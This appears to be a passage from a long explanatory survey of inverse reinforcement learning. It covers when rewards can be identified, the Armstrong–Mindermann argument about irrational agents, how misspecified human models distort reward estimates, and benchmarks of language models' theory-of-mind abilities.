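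According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the method fails if a rival is a shaped version of the true reward in both environments. For example, the council might instead reroute the right road to a third place, from which the walk home is worth 0. The true reward and the rival would still agree, so the observer would learn nothing about which is correct.

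Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test that a computer can run before anyone observes a choice. The test uses a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors of the two environments. With n situations, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix (the number of independent equations it contains) is 2n − 1. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies may still produce large errors in the reward.

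Rolland and colleagues also prove that some facts stay hidden however many environments the observer sees. Suppose Ana dislikes rain. The observer may learn from her choices that she prefers the near café when it rains, but not how much worse a wet morning is for her than a dry one, because nothing she does affects the weather. The observer doesn't need to know this to predict her walks, but it would matter for predicting whether she would move to a drier city.

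Using people with different discount factors requires the observer to know those factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines a toy problem with two people and finds, for every pair of discount factors tried, a reward function that reproduces both people's behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

Watching a man cook for his family every night may not show whether he enjoys cooking or enjoys pleasing them. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that even an observer who knows how altruistic each person is can't fully determine what they want for themselves without seeing them in more than one group.

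### Knowing the value of one action

The observer could also reject the rival if he knew that walking home from the lake was worth 0 to the hiker. Magnac and Thesmar proved that knowing the reward of one action in every situation is enough to recover all the others, given the person's policy, her discount factor and the transition probabilities. Kang sets out the calculation for someone who follows the softmax with β = 1:

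1. For any two actions, take the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This gives the difference between their total values.
2. Use the known reward to work out the total value of each situation.
3. Subtract the discounted value of what follows each action from the action's total value. The remainder is its reward.

Kang gives the example of a manager deciding when to replace bus engines. If the observer already knows what a new engine costs, replacing the engine can serve as the known action.

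Economists often don't know the value of any action, so they set one action's value to zero. Kang calls this a normalisation, because it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. But *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that setting a value to zero can still lead to false predictions.

In one example, firms decide whether to enter or leave a market. If the researcher wrongly sets the fixed costs of staying in business to zero, the model overestimates profits. To match the firms' actual choices, it must also overestimate the cost of entering and the amount a firm recovers when it closes. The model fits the data perfectly, but it exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs, because it overestimates those costs.

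### Predictions that every compatible reward shares

An observer can sometimes predict how behaviour will change without knowing which reward is right. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that every reward function that fits the data gives the same prediction when someone removes an option or changes its reward by a known amount. For example, a toll of 2 on the right road would make going left better for the hiker under both the true reward and the rival. But the predictions generally differ when the consequences of an action change, as when the council reroutes the road.

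The distinction matters for real policies. In a study of American farmland, Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared two versions of a model with different assumptions about the costs of changing how land is used. Both predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in the returns from crops, but they predicted opposite responses to a higher cost of replanting crops, which a fertiliser tax might cause. The researchers also prove that even when all compatible rewards lead to the same prediction of what people will do, they may lead to different predictions of how much better or worse off people will be.

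When the predictions differ, the observer can still report their range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues do this in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* because the data fully determine only a narrow set of predictions.

The same approach works when the observer knows someone's goal but not their beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows what outcome it is trying to maximise, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that it correctly predicts the effects of each treatment on its usual patients. The observer wants to predict its choice for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. Depending on how the system thinks the treatments work, it could expect the second treatment to be anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better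 than the first, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If the whole range of possible differences were above zero, the observer could be sure that the system would choose the second treatment.

### When the person might be irrational in any way

The observer has so far known how the hiker turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what he could infer without knowing this. They let him know her complete policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation. His task is to split it into a reward function R and a planner p, which is their term for a behavioural model:

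p(R) = π

They prove that every possible reward function fits, as long as the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. The proof is short, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three simple but absurd pairs, which they call degenerate. Applied to Ana, they are:

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Ana wants nothing and acts as she does anyway |
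| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | Ana wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | Ana always does what she least wants to do |

How a friend should treat Ana depends on which of these pairs is correct. If Ana wants nothing, it doesn't matter what he does. If she wants to do exactly what she does, he should leave her alone. If she always does what she least wants to do, he should stop her.

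If any of the possible rewards could be the true one, no strategy for helping her is safe. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best possible policy. Whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest that any policy could have.

Suppose a friend must choose one of two cafés for Ana, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If he picks one himself, she could lose as much as 2 compared with the other. If he tosses a coin, her average loss is at most 1, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

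Watching Ana in more environments wouldn't show which pair is right, because every pair in the table reproduces her complete policy, including what she would do if somebody moved the roads. By contrast, the hiker's two rewards gave different predictions after the council rerouted the road because the observer assumed the same planner for both. An observer who already knows Ana's policy can predict her perfectly without knowing which pair is right. He needs to know that only if he wants to help her or identify which of her actions were mistakes.

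### Does the simplest explanation win?

The degenerate pairs seem contrived, and Occam's razor appears to give a reason to reject them. Scientists usually follow this principle by preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence, and "Ana likes the coffee there" sounds simpler than "Ana always does what she least wants to do".

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. By this measure, the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest that fit Ana's behaviour. Any such pair must contain enough information to produce her policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines of code to produce any of the degenerate pairs.

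Simplicity also can't reliably distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. Suppose p and R describe Ana's planning and wants correctly. An observer can reverse the reward, and also reverse the planner so that it treats good as bad. The two changes cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed explanation is only slightly longer than the original. Suppose these are the only two explanations, each extra bit of program makes an explanation half as likely, and the reversal takes two bits. The observer should then think there is a 20% chance that Ana wants the opposite of everything she seems to want.

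Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair also depends on judgements about what is rational, which people don't always agree on. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) studied the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

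The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so a programmer could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this objection and limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but this doesn't seem to be a serious problem for their argument, because anyone who designed a language to make the sensible pair short would be building in the assumptions that the observer lacks.

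Their claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is less secure, and they present it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complex, so the sensible pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce it. If Ana really acts by making imperfect plans to get what she wants, the shortest program for her behaviour might include her wants and her biases. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because a programmer would have to add to that program to produce them.

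A critic could also object that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which we don't usually conclude. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and a "law" that merely lists everything that happens would fit the evidence too.

Much of physics aims to predict what will happen, including in circumstances nobody has observed, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict everything Ana would do. He wants to know which parts of her behaviour reflect her wants and which are mistakes, and there may be no clear division between the two in her brain. Even if the critic is right about the three degenerate pairs, the reversed explanation is only slightly more complex than the sensible one.

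### How people agree about each other's mistakes

People nevertheless manage to interpret one another. If a man keeps pushing a door marked "pull", almost everyone watching will agree that he wants to open it and is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their result applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

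Shah and colleagues made this kind of assumption when they treated their simulated people as close to rational. Such assumptions can be useful without being exactly right. But widespread agreement doesn't show they are true, since people who share a false assumption also agree with one another. The agreement has limits too. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

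An observer could ask Ana whether she meant to walk past the near café. But Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's own assessments can settle the matter, because people are only partly aware of their own biases and even the order of the questions can change their answers.

A more basic difficulty is that speaking is also behaviour. If Ana says she likes the far café's coffee, the anti-greedy explanation can account for that too, as the thing she least wanted to say. To treat her answer as evidence, the observer must assume that she is usually sincere and has some idea of what she wants.

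These assumptions seem much safer than a detailed theory of her biases. One commenter on a post by Armstrong suggests that a good way to ask people about their preferences might reduce the number of assumptions needed, though it wouldn't eliminate them.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a similar idea to teaching robots. After a person demonstrates a task, the researchers ask her for more demonstrations in which she pays attention to particular features. They assume that what she wants stays the same and only her attention changes. This helps the robot distinguish features she doesn't care about from features she overlooked.

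Looking inside someone's head might also help, but it too would require assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing as confidently as if he held them. Alice matches his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe he will win because he seems so confident.

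If we could read the procedure in Alice's brain, we might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which signals in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

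## What a wrong model of the person does to the estimate

An observer can't infer what Ana wants without a behavioural model, and every behavioural model so far is wrong to some degree. Skalse cites Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. If a nearly correct model always gave a nearly correct reward function, psychologists could gradually improve the estimates by refining the model. But if tiny mistakes in the model can ruin the estimate, improving the model may not make the estimate any safer.

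### Wrong about options, information or plans

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans describe three mistakes that an observer could easily make. One is to think that the person had an option they didn't have. Suppose a man climbs four flights of stairs every morning because he doesn't have the key card for the lift. An observer who thinks he could have taken the lift will conclude that he likes stairs or hates lifts, and might recommend him a top-floor flat in a building without a lift. Skalse cites Freedman and colleagues (2020), who show that a wrong list of options can have catastrophic effects on the estimate.

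An observer can also be wrong about what the person knew, as in Ana's case. If someone walks to a closed café and back, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. Similarly, a program that doesn't account for forgetting might infer that someone who repeatedly resets her password enjoys resetting it.

The third error is to miss a long-term plan. Suppose a student spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that correctly identifies her goal but misjudges two days is right on only 98. An observer who chose the model that predicts best would therefore get her motive wrong, and would expect her to carry on with the boring work even if someone offered her a shortcut to the goal.

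The available data make this mistake more likely. A website may record that a student read her course notes every evening, but not that she passed the exam and got an internship. Many datasets also cover a large number of people for only a short time each, which makes it hard to reconstruct any one person's plan.

### When a nearly perfect model fails

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure a model's error by its divergence from the person's real policy. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's real probability to the probability the model gives it, and it is zero when the two agree.

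The discouraging result applies when the actions form a continuum, such as the positions of a dial. Suppose a woman likes the cold but has an odd weakness for a band of positions at the very top of her heating dial. The band is so narrow that she hardly ever lands in it, so her policy is almost identical to that of a noisily rational person who likes the cold. But an observer who assumes that she is noisily rational, and sees only the one time she turns the dial all the way up, will conclude that she likes heat.

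Hong and colleagues prove that for any set of observations and any limit on the model's error, however small, someone can construct a case where the squared error in the estimated reward exceeds half the largest possible value. But the construction puts the person's quirk exactly where the observations are, and they think this is unlikely in practice.

Their encouraging result is a limit on the average error:

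E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* is the person's true reward parameters and θ̃ is the estimate. D is the divergence between her real policy π* and the model π̃, averaged over the situations she gets into. Halving D halves the upper bound on the squared error.

This holds only if both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a parameter, must always curve downwards by at least an amount c. So once an action starts becoming less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. This often seems reasonable. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her won't make her switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which going up is the best move when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and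 10, but not in between.

Even when the condition holds, the limit can be very loose. Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 chooses between two options whose values might differ enough for her to pick one of them 99% of the time. Then c is at most about 0.01, so the formula multiplies the divergence by about 200.

Hong and colleagues also put an upper bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. If there are two actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the observer assumes a γ of 0.90 when the true value is 0.89, their formula allows a divergence of up to 3.6. The divergence would be that large if the person always took an action to which the model gave a 2.6% chance. The result shows that better models eventually give better estimates, but not that a particular model is good enough.

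### Lava, lunar landings and ten humans

Hong and colleagues then tested how large the errors are in practice. In one set of experiments, simulated people crossed a grid to reach a goal whose value the observer had to estimate. They could stop early at a waypoint worth 1, and had to avoid lava that would trap them. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this chance and others were short-sighted, but the observer assumed they were noisily rational and made neither mistake. On all three maps, the error in the estimated reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the observer's model and the person.

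The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position, as a fraction of the screen's width, from how simulated pilots flew. These pilots either misjudged their engines or were still learning.

Finally, the researchers recorded 10 people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer started with a model of a near-perfect pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed the imitation into it. The estimate became more accurate as the model came closer to the players. There was no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the estimate.

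This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Each task had only one unknown number, and the researchers merged the ten players into a single policy. They also improved the model by mixing in the right answer, which can only bring it closer to the truth. In practice, a psychologist who replaces one theory of human error with another may correct one mistake but introduce a new one.

### Which mistakes each model tolerates

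Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observer has unlimited data and ask which errors in his model of the person still leave him sure of reaching the right conclusion. They use two standards for a right conclusion. One requires the estimated reward to identify the same best policies as the true reward, and the other requires it to rank every possible policy in the same order.

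| What the observer assumes | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the assumption is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness, and some others that are hard to describe | A wrong weight on randomness |

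An estimate that assumes Boltzmann rationality can meet the easier standard even if the person's mistakes don't follow the softmax, as long as she takes the best action most often. Ana, for example, only has to go to the better café more often than the worse one. The result therefore doesn't cover a short-sighted person who reliably walks to the smaller of two rewards.

A wrong β doesn't change the ranking because it only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a reward learned from someone slightly mistaken about her objective works about as well in new environments as her own behaviour does. This result assumes that a single reward, close to the true one, explains her behaviour in every environment.

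But β still matters if the observer has fixed part of the reward in advance. Suppose he knows that the far café takes Ana 2 more units of effort to reach than the near one, and sees her go there 80% of the time. If β is really 1, she values its coffee 3.4 units more than the near café's. If he assumes β is 0.5, he will estimate the difference at 4.8 units. He is right that she prefers going to the far café. But if the far café moves and takes another 2 units of effort to reach, he will expect her to go there 60% of the time, when she will actually go 35% of the time.

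### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models can guarantee the correct optimal policies if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the situation. In 2023, they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct answer, but left the question for later work.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this isn't guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions with a STARC metric, which ignores differences that don't affect how they rank policies. A distance of 0 means they rank all policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and two unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount,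 the observer can't be sure of getting closer than 0.5 to the true reward function. The only exception is when actions don't affect what happens next.

An example adapted from an appendix to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows why. Suppose the hiker can walk straight home, which is worth 0 to her, or go home by way of a lake. Her γ is 0.91, but the observer thinks it is 0.89.

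| | True reward | A reward the observer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the lake | 1 | 90 |
| Walking home from the lake | 0 | −100 |
| Total for the lake route if γ is 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for the lake route if γ is 0.91 | 1 | −1 |

Both rewards explain her choices equally well under the γ the observer assumes. But under her real γ, the inferred reward implies she should walk straight home. If the observer uses that reward to help her, he will send her the wrong way.

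The inferred reward goes wrong only because it contains two huge amounts that nearly cancel out. If the observer had ruled out any reward larger than 10 in magnitude, the lake route would have been worth at least 0.8 at her real γ, and he would have given her the right advice. The closer his γ is to hers, the larger the cancelling amounts must be for him to give the wrong advice. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward has to satisfy the restriction too.

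An observer's wrong belief about the consequences of actions can distort the estimate in a similar way. Suppose a woman on an icy field keeps stepping east, and each step is equally likely to carry her due east, north-east or south-east. An observer who doesn't know about the ice will conclude that she likes going due east. But she might dislike going due east (a value of −1) and enjoy sliding diagonally (a value of 2), so that a step east is worth 1 to her on average. If the ice melted, she would stop stepping east. Few people have such preferences, but her behaviour on the ice is consistent with them.

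### Why the two sets of results differ

The results of Hong and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate are compatible because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny even when two reward functions rank everything in opposite orders. If Ana values the far café at 0.001 more than the near one and the observer estimates 0.001 less, the error is tiny by this measure but the largest possible on a STARC metric. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. Ana loses almost nothing if someone sends her to the wrong café, but the observer is wrong about which one she prefers.

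The two results also rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the policies are log-concave and that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate say the second assumption is false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues' encouraging result concerns the average error, whereas Skalse and Abate say a guarantee fails if there is a single bad case. Neither result shows how often bad cases occur.

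An observer who estimates a few numbers with sensible limits, such as how much a commuter values a minute saved, is closer to the situation that Hong and colleagues describe. An observer who estimates millions of numbers and wants to use them in a new environment has more reason to worry about the situation in Skalse and Abate's work. According to Skalse's summary, simulations by Chan and colleagues also suggest that reducing the model's error usually helps.

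### What if there is no single reward function?

All these results assume that the person has a true reward function to compare the estimate with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often don't have one. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or beauty, and may weigh these differently in different contexts.

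They also argue that preferences can be incomplete. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and moving to a richer one without political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. If she did regard them as equally good, an extra $100 a year for moving should persuade her to move, but it probably wouldn't. A reward function gives each option one number, so it has to represent her hesitation as a tie or as noise.

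Another problem is that an ordinary reward function depends only on the present situation and action. If Ana goes to the far café because she promised to meet Ruth there, the observer can represent this only if his description of the situation includes the promise. Otherwise he will probably attribute her choice to a preference for the café's coffee rather than to loyalty to Ruth.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly accept the natural reply that a reward function can be useful without being exactly true. They describe utility functions as approximate at best, but useful because they are compact. A list of every comparison someone would make between possible futures would be enormous, and would give little guidance about a choice that wasn't on it.

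The approximation seems good when people routinely trade one thing for another, such as paying tolls to save time. It seems much worse for emigration, where the person may still be deciding how to weigh freedom against money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly consider reward learning unsuitable outside narrow tasks and contexts in which people are willing to make such trade-offs.

A recommended way to model mistakes is to assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, an approach called resource rationality. It can explain habits, for example, as a way to avoid the effort of planning. This gives the observer a reason to expect some errors more than others, so he doesn't need a complete list of biases. He still has to check the assumption about how people think.

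### Checking the estimate

The most informative check is usually to change the environment and see whether the estimate predicts what the person does. If someone offers the student a shortcut to her goal and she takes it, she probably wasn't working for the pleasure of the work. Steinhardt and Evans suggest paying particular attention to predictions closely tied to the reward, because a model can get these wrong and still score very well on average. One changed environment may not be enough, as in the example of the hiker's rerouted roads. But Rawat and Rust mention a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments can guarantee that a reward will transfer, even if they don't identify it completely.

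But a reward can pass this test every time and still misrepresent what someone values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. They argue that he may still not value smoking, and that a machine meant to help him shouldn't offer him cigarettes.

An observer can also repeat the estimate with different behavioural models and see whether the conclusion changes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, and the observer has to infer how much she values finishing.

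Suppose a person keeps putting off a task, and an observer is estimating how much she values finishing it. After six days of waiting, a model that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less than 1 to her. When she does the work on day nine, the model treats her whole record as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring. Because the models disagree, the observer has reason not to trust the first one on day six. Agreement would have been less informative, because two models can share a mistake. If both assume that she knows the deadline, for example, comparing them won't reveal that she has the wrong date in her diary.

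A fitted model's errors, known as residuals, may also contain a pattern. Suppose a model correctly predicts that Ana will go to the near café on 20% of mornings. If one morning in five is rainy, and she goes there on 60% of rainy mornings and 10% of dry ones, the model has the right average but misses the effect of rain. Errors that shrink over time might mean she is still learning what she likes.

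This check can't reveal a pattern in something the observer hasn't recorded. It also works badly when the reward function is flexible enough to absorb the errors, as happened with the gated road in Nottingham. The hiker's inferred reward leaves no pattern because it fits her choices perfectly.

Finally, the observer can compare the estimate with what the person says she wants. This could help with the smoker, if he says he wishes he didn't smoke. But he might say so only to please a doctor, and the question may shape his answer. If a person's words and actions disagree, the observer learns that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the estimate, the person's answer or the person's behaviour.

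Choices that a person made after careful thought may help show what she values. Steinhardt and Evans report the view that people's decisions tend to match their values better when they have spent more time on them, consulted experts or tried the options first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also give these decisions more weight. But a person can deliberate for weeks using false information, and many of the choices an observer wants to predict take only a few seconds.

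## Language models as predictors of people

An observer who doesn't trust any behavioural model could instead describe Ana's morning to a large language model and ask where she will buy her coffee. He wouldn't have to list her options, write down a reward function or choose a value for β. A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of which describes what people did and why. This is in effect imitation learning, but of people in general rather than Ana.

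The observer could also ask the language model what Ana wants or believes. Suppose she wrongly thinks the near café is closed. A model might name that belief correctly but fail to predict that she will therefore walk to the far café. Or it might predict her walk but fail to use her belief when choosing its own action, for example by not telling her that the near café is open. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and models that do well at one often do badly at another.

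### Naming what someone believes

Early tests mostly used false-belief stories like the one about Vicki's violin. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the dispute that followed. Michal Kosinski (2024) tested GPT-4 on forty newly written stories and found that it solved about as many as six-year-olds. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony, though its training text probably included many of the test stories.

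Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that small changes to a story could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, answer wrongly. If a bag of popcorn had the label "chocolate", the model correctly answered that someone who found the bag would expect chocolate. But it could give the same answer when the bag was transparent. In later work, stating that people can see through a transparent bag removed many such errors, which suggested that they came from a failure to infer this.

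Newer models do well on the simple stories. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 estimated how likely someone was to look for an object in each container. It gave about 100% to the container where the person believed the object was and 0% to the one that actually held it. It showed none of the egocentric bias that psychologists look for in people.

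Beliefs about beliefs are much harder. A fourth-order question might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all four were together when they saw the cake being moved, that one event is enough to answer the question. In one earlier benchmark, only 2.5% of fourth-order questions required keeping track of four separate events.

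The researchers therefore wrote questions without this shortcut and gave them to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Average accuracy fell from 73.5% on first-order questions to 20.0% on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol did best on both, with 92.0% and 32.5%. People got about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions right, but they couldn't reread the stories.

Accuracy on fourth-order questions about narratives was 76% when GPT-6 Sol only had to write down who saw what and an ordinary program worked out the nested beliefs from that record, compared with 42% when the model used step-by-step reasoning alone.

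These scores don't show how a model reaches its answers. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside two older models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. They wrote pairs of stories that differed, for example, in whether Alice saw something move. They then recorded the activity of one small component at a time as the model read one story, copied it into the same component as the model read the other, and measured how far this shifted the model's answer.

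One group of components responded when Alice's belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the location. Mostly the same components responded to photographs that had gone out of date, and to code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. In Qwen, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with the pattern for code. A signal extracted from the photograph stories shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than one extracted from the belief stories.

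This mechanism seems to treat a false belief as just another out-of-date record, whereas one human brain region responds considerably more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also process beliefs in some special way, and they tested no recent frontier model. A general mechanism can still give the right answer. But people, unlike photographs, have desires and act on them, so a model could be excellent at spotting out-of-date records and still be poor at predicting what Alice will do next.

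### From the belief to the action

The best-known test of this step is *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. *SimpleToM* asked 21 models whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives results for five of the models.

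| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. The models often judged Mary as if she knew what the reader knows, even though they had correctly answered that she didn't.

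When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet what the person knew, by putting the model's own answer to that question in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 96.9% on actions and 84.1% on judgements. Asking it to think step by step raised accuracy only to 77.2% and 39.4%. So the model could use the belief when it was in the prompt, but usually didn't without the reminder. The reminder worked less well for GPT-4o, which still got only 42.2% of the judgements right.

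GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model in that study. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same gap in three small models and say it is an open question whether frontier models have it too. Their results also suggest caution about the exact scores, because how researchers word the questions or score the answers can apparently change the result by about ten points. They report that Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on what people know and 28.9% on what they will do, whereas Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model.

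In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on real conversations, including counselling sessions. They gave each model a description of a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, but not the conversation itself, and asked which of four continuations fitted. Most models scored around 25% or less, no better than guessing, although they could usually identify the same mental states when given the conversation. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, at about 83%.

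The task is artificial because it withholds what the speakers have just said, which anyone predicting a conversation would normally know. Accuracy rose as the researchers restored the dialogue. But a professional counsellor correctly answered all 20 questions in a sample, so the descriptions contained enough information for an expert.

The gap matters for anyone using a language model to help people. Saxena and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recognises that a user is unaware of a risk but doesn't predict that she will therefore take it. If an assistant in the supermarket predicts that Mary will put the can back, it has no reason to warn her.

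### Using a belief to choose what to do

Riemer and colleagues had language models play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used opponents that adapt, and compared 2,099 copies of models from four families with 251 people.

In one game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tried to anticipate how the player would react to its own past moves. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In rock-paper-scissors, it scored higher than people against opponents at all three levels of sophistication, and it did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

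In the inspection game, the older models earned more when asked to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though the employer had only two possible moves and the model predicted the right one less than half the time. Groups that switched between moves more often tended to earn more, so some of the improvement may have come from less repetitive play. A higher payoff therefore doesn't show that a player has understood its opponent.

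To separate the two, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew what each one expected and how likely it was to make each move. When they told GPT-5.4 what the opponent believed, it chose the best action in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%. The test was small, with 54 decisions in each condition. When GPT-5.4 had to work out the opponent's belief from past moves, its estimates were less accurate than answering 50% every time.

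Persuasion shows a similar contrast. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader had to get a target to choose the persuader's favourite of three policies by revealing facts about them. The target would reject that policy if the persuader revealed no facts or all of them. The persuader had to reveal the right two facts, which depended on what the target valued and already knew. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions honestly and always chose the policy that best fitted its values.

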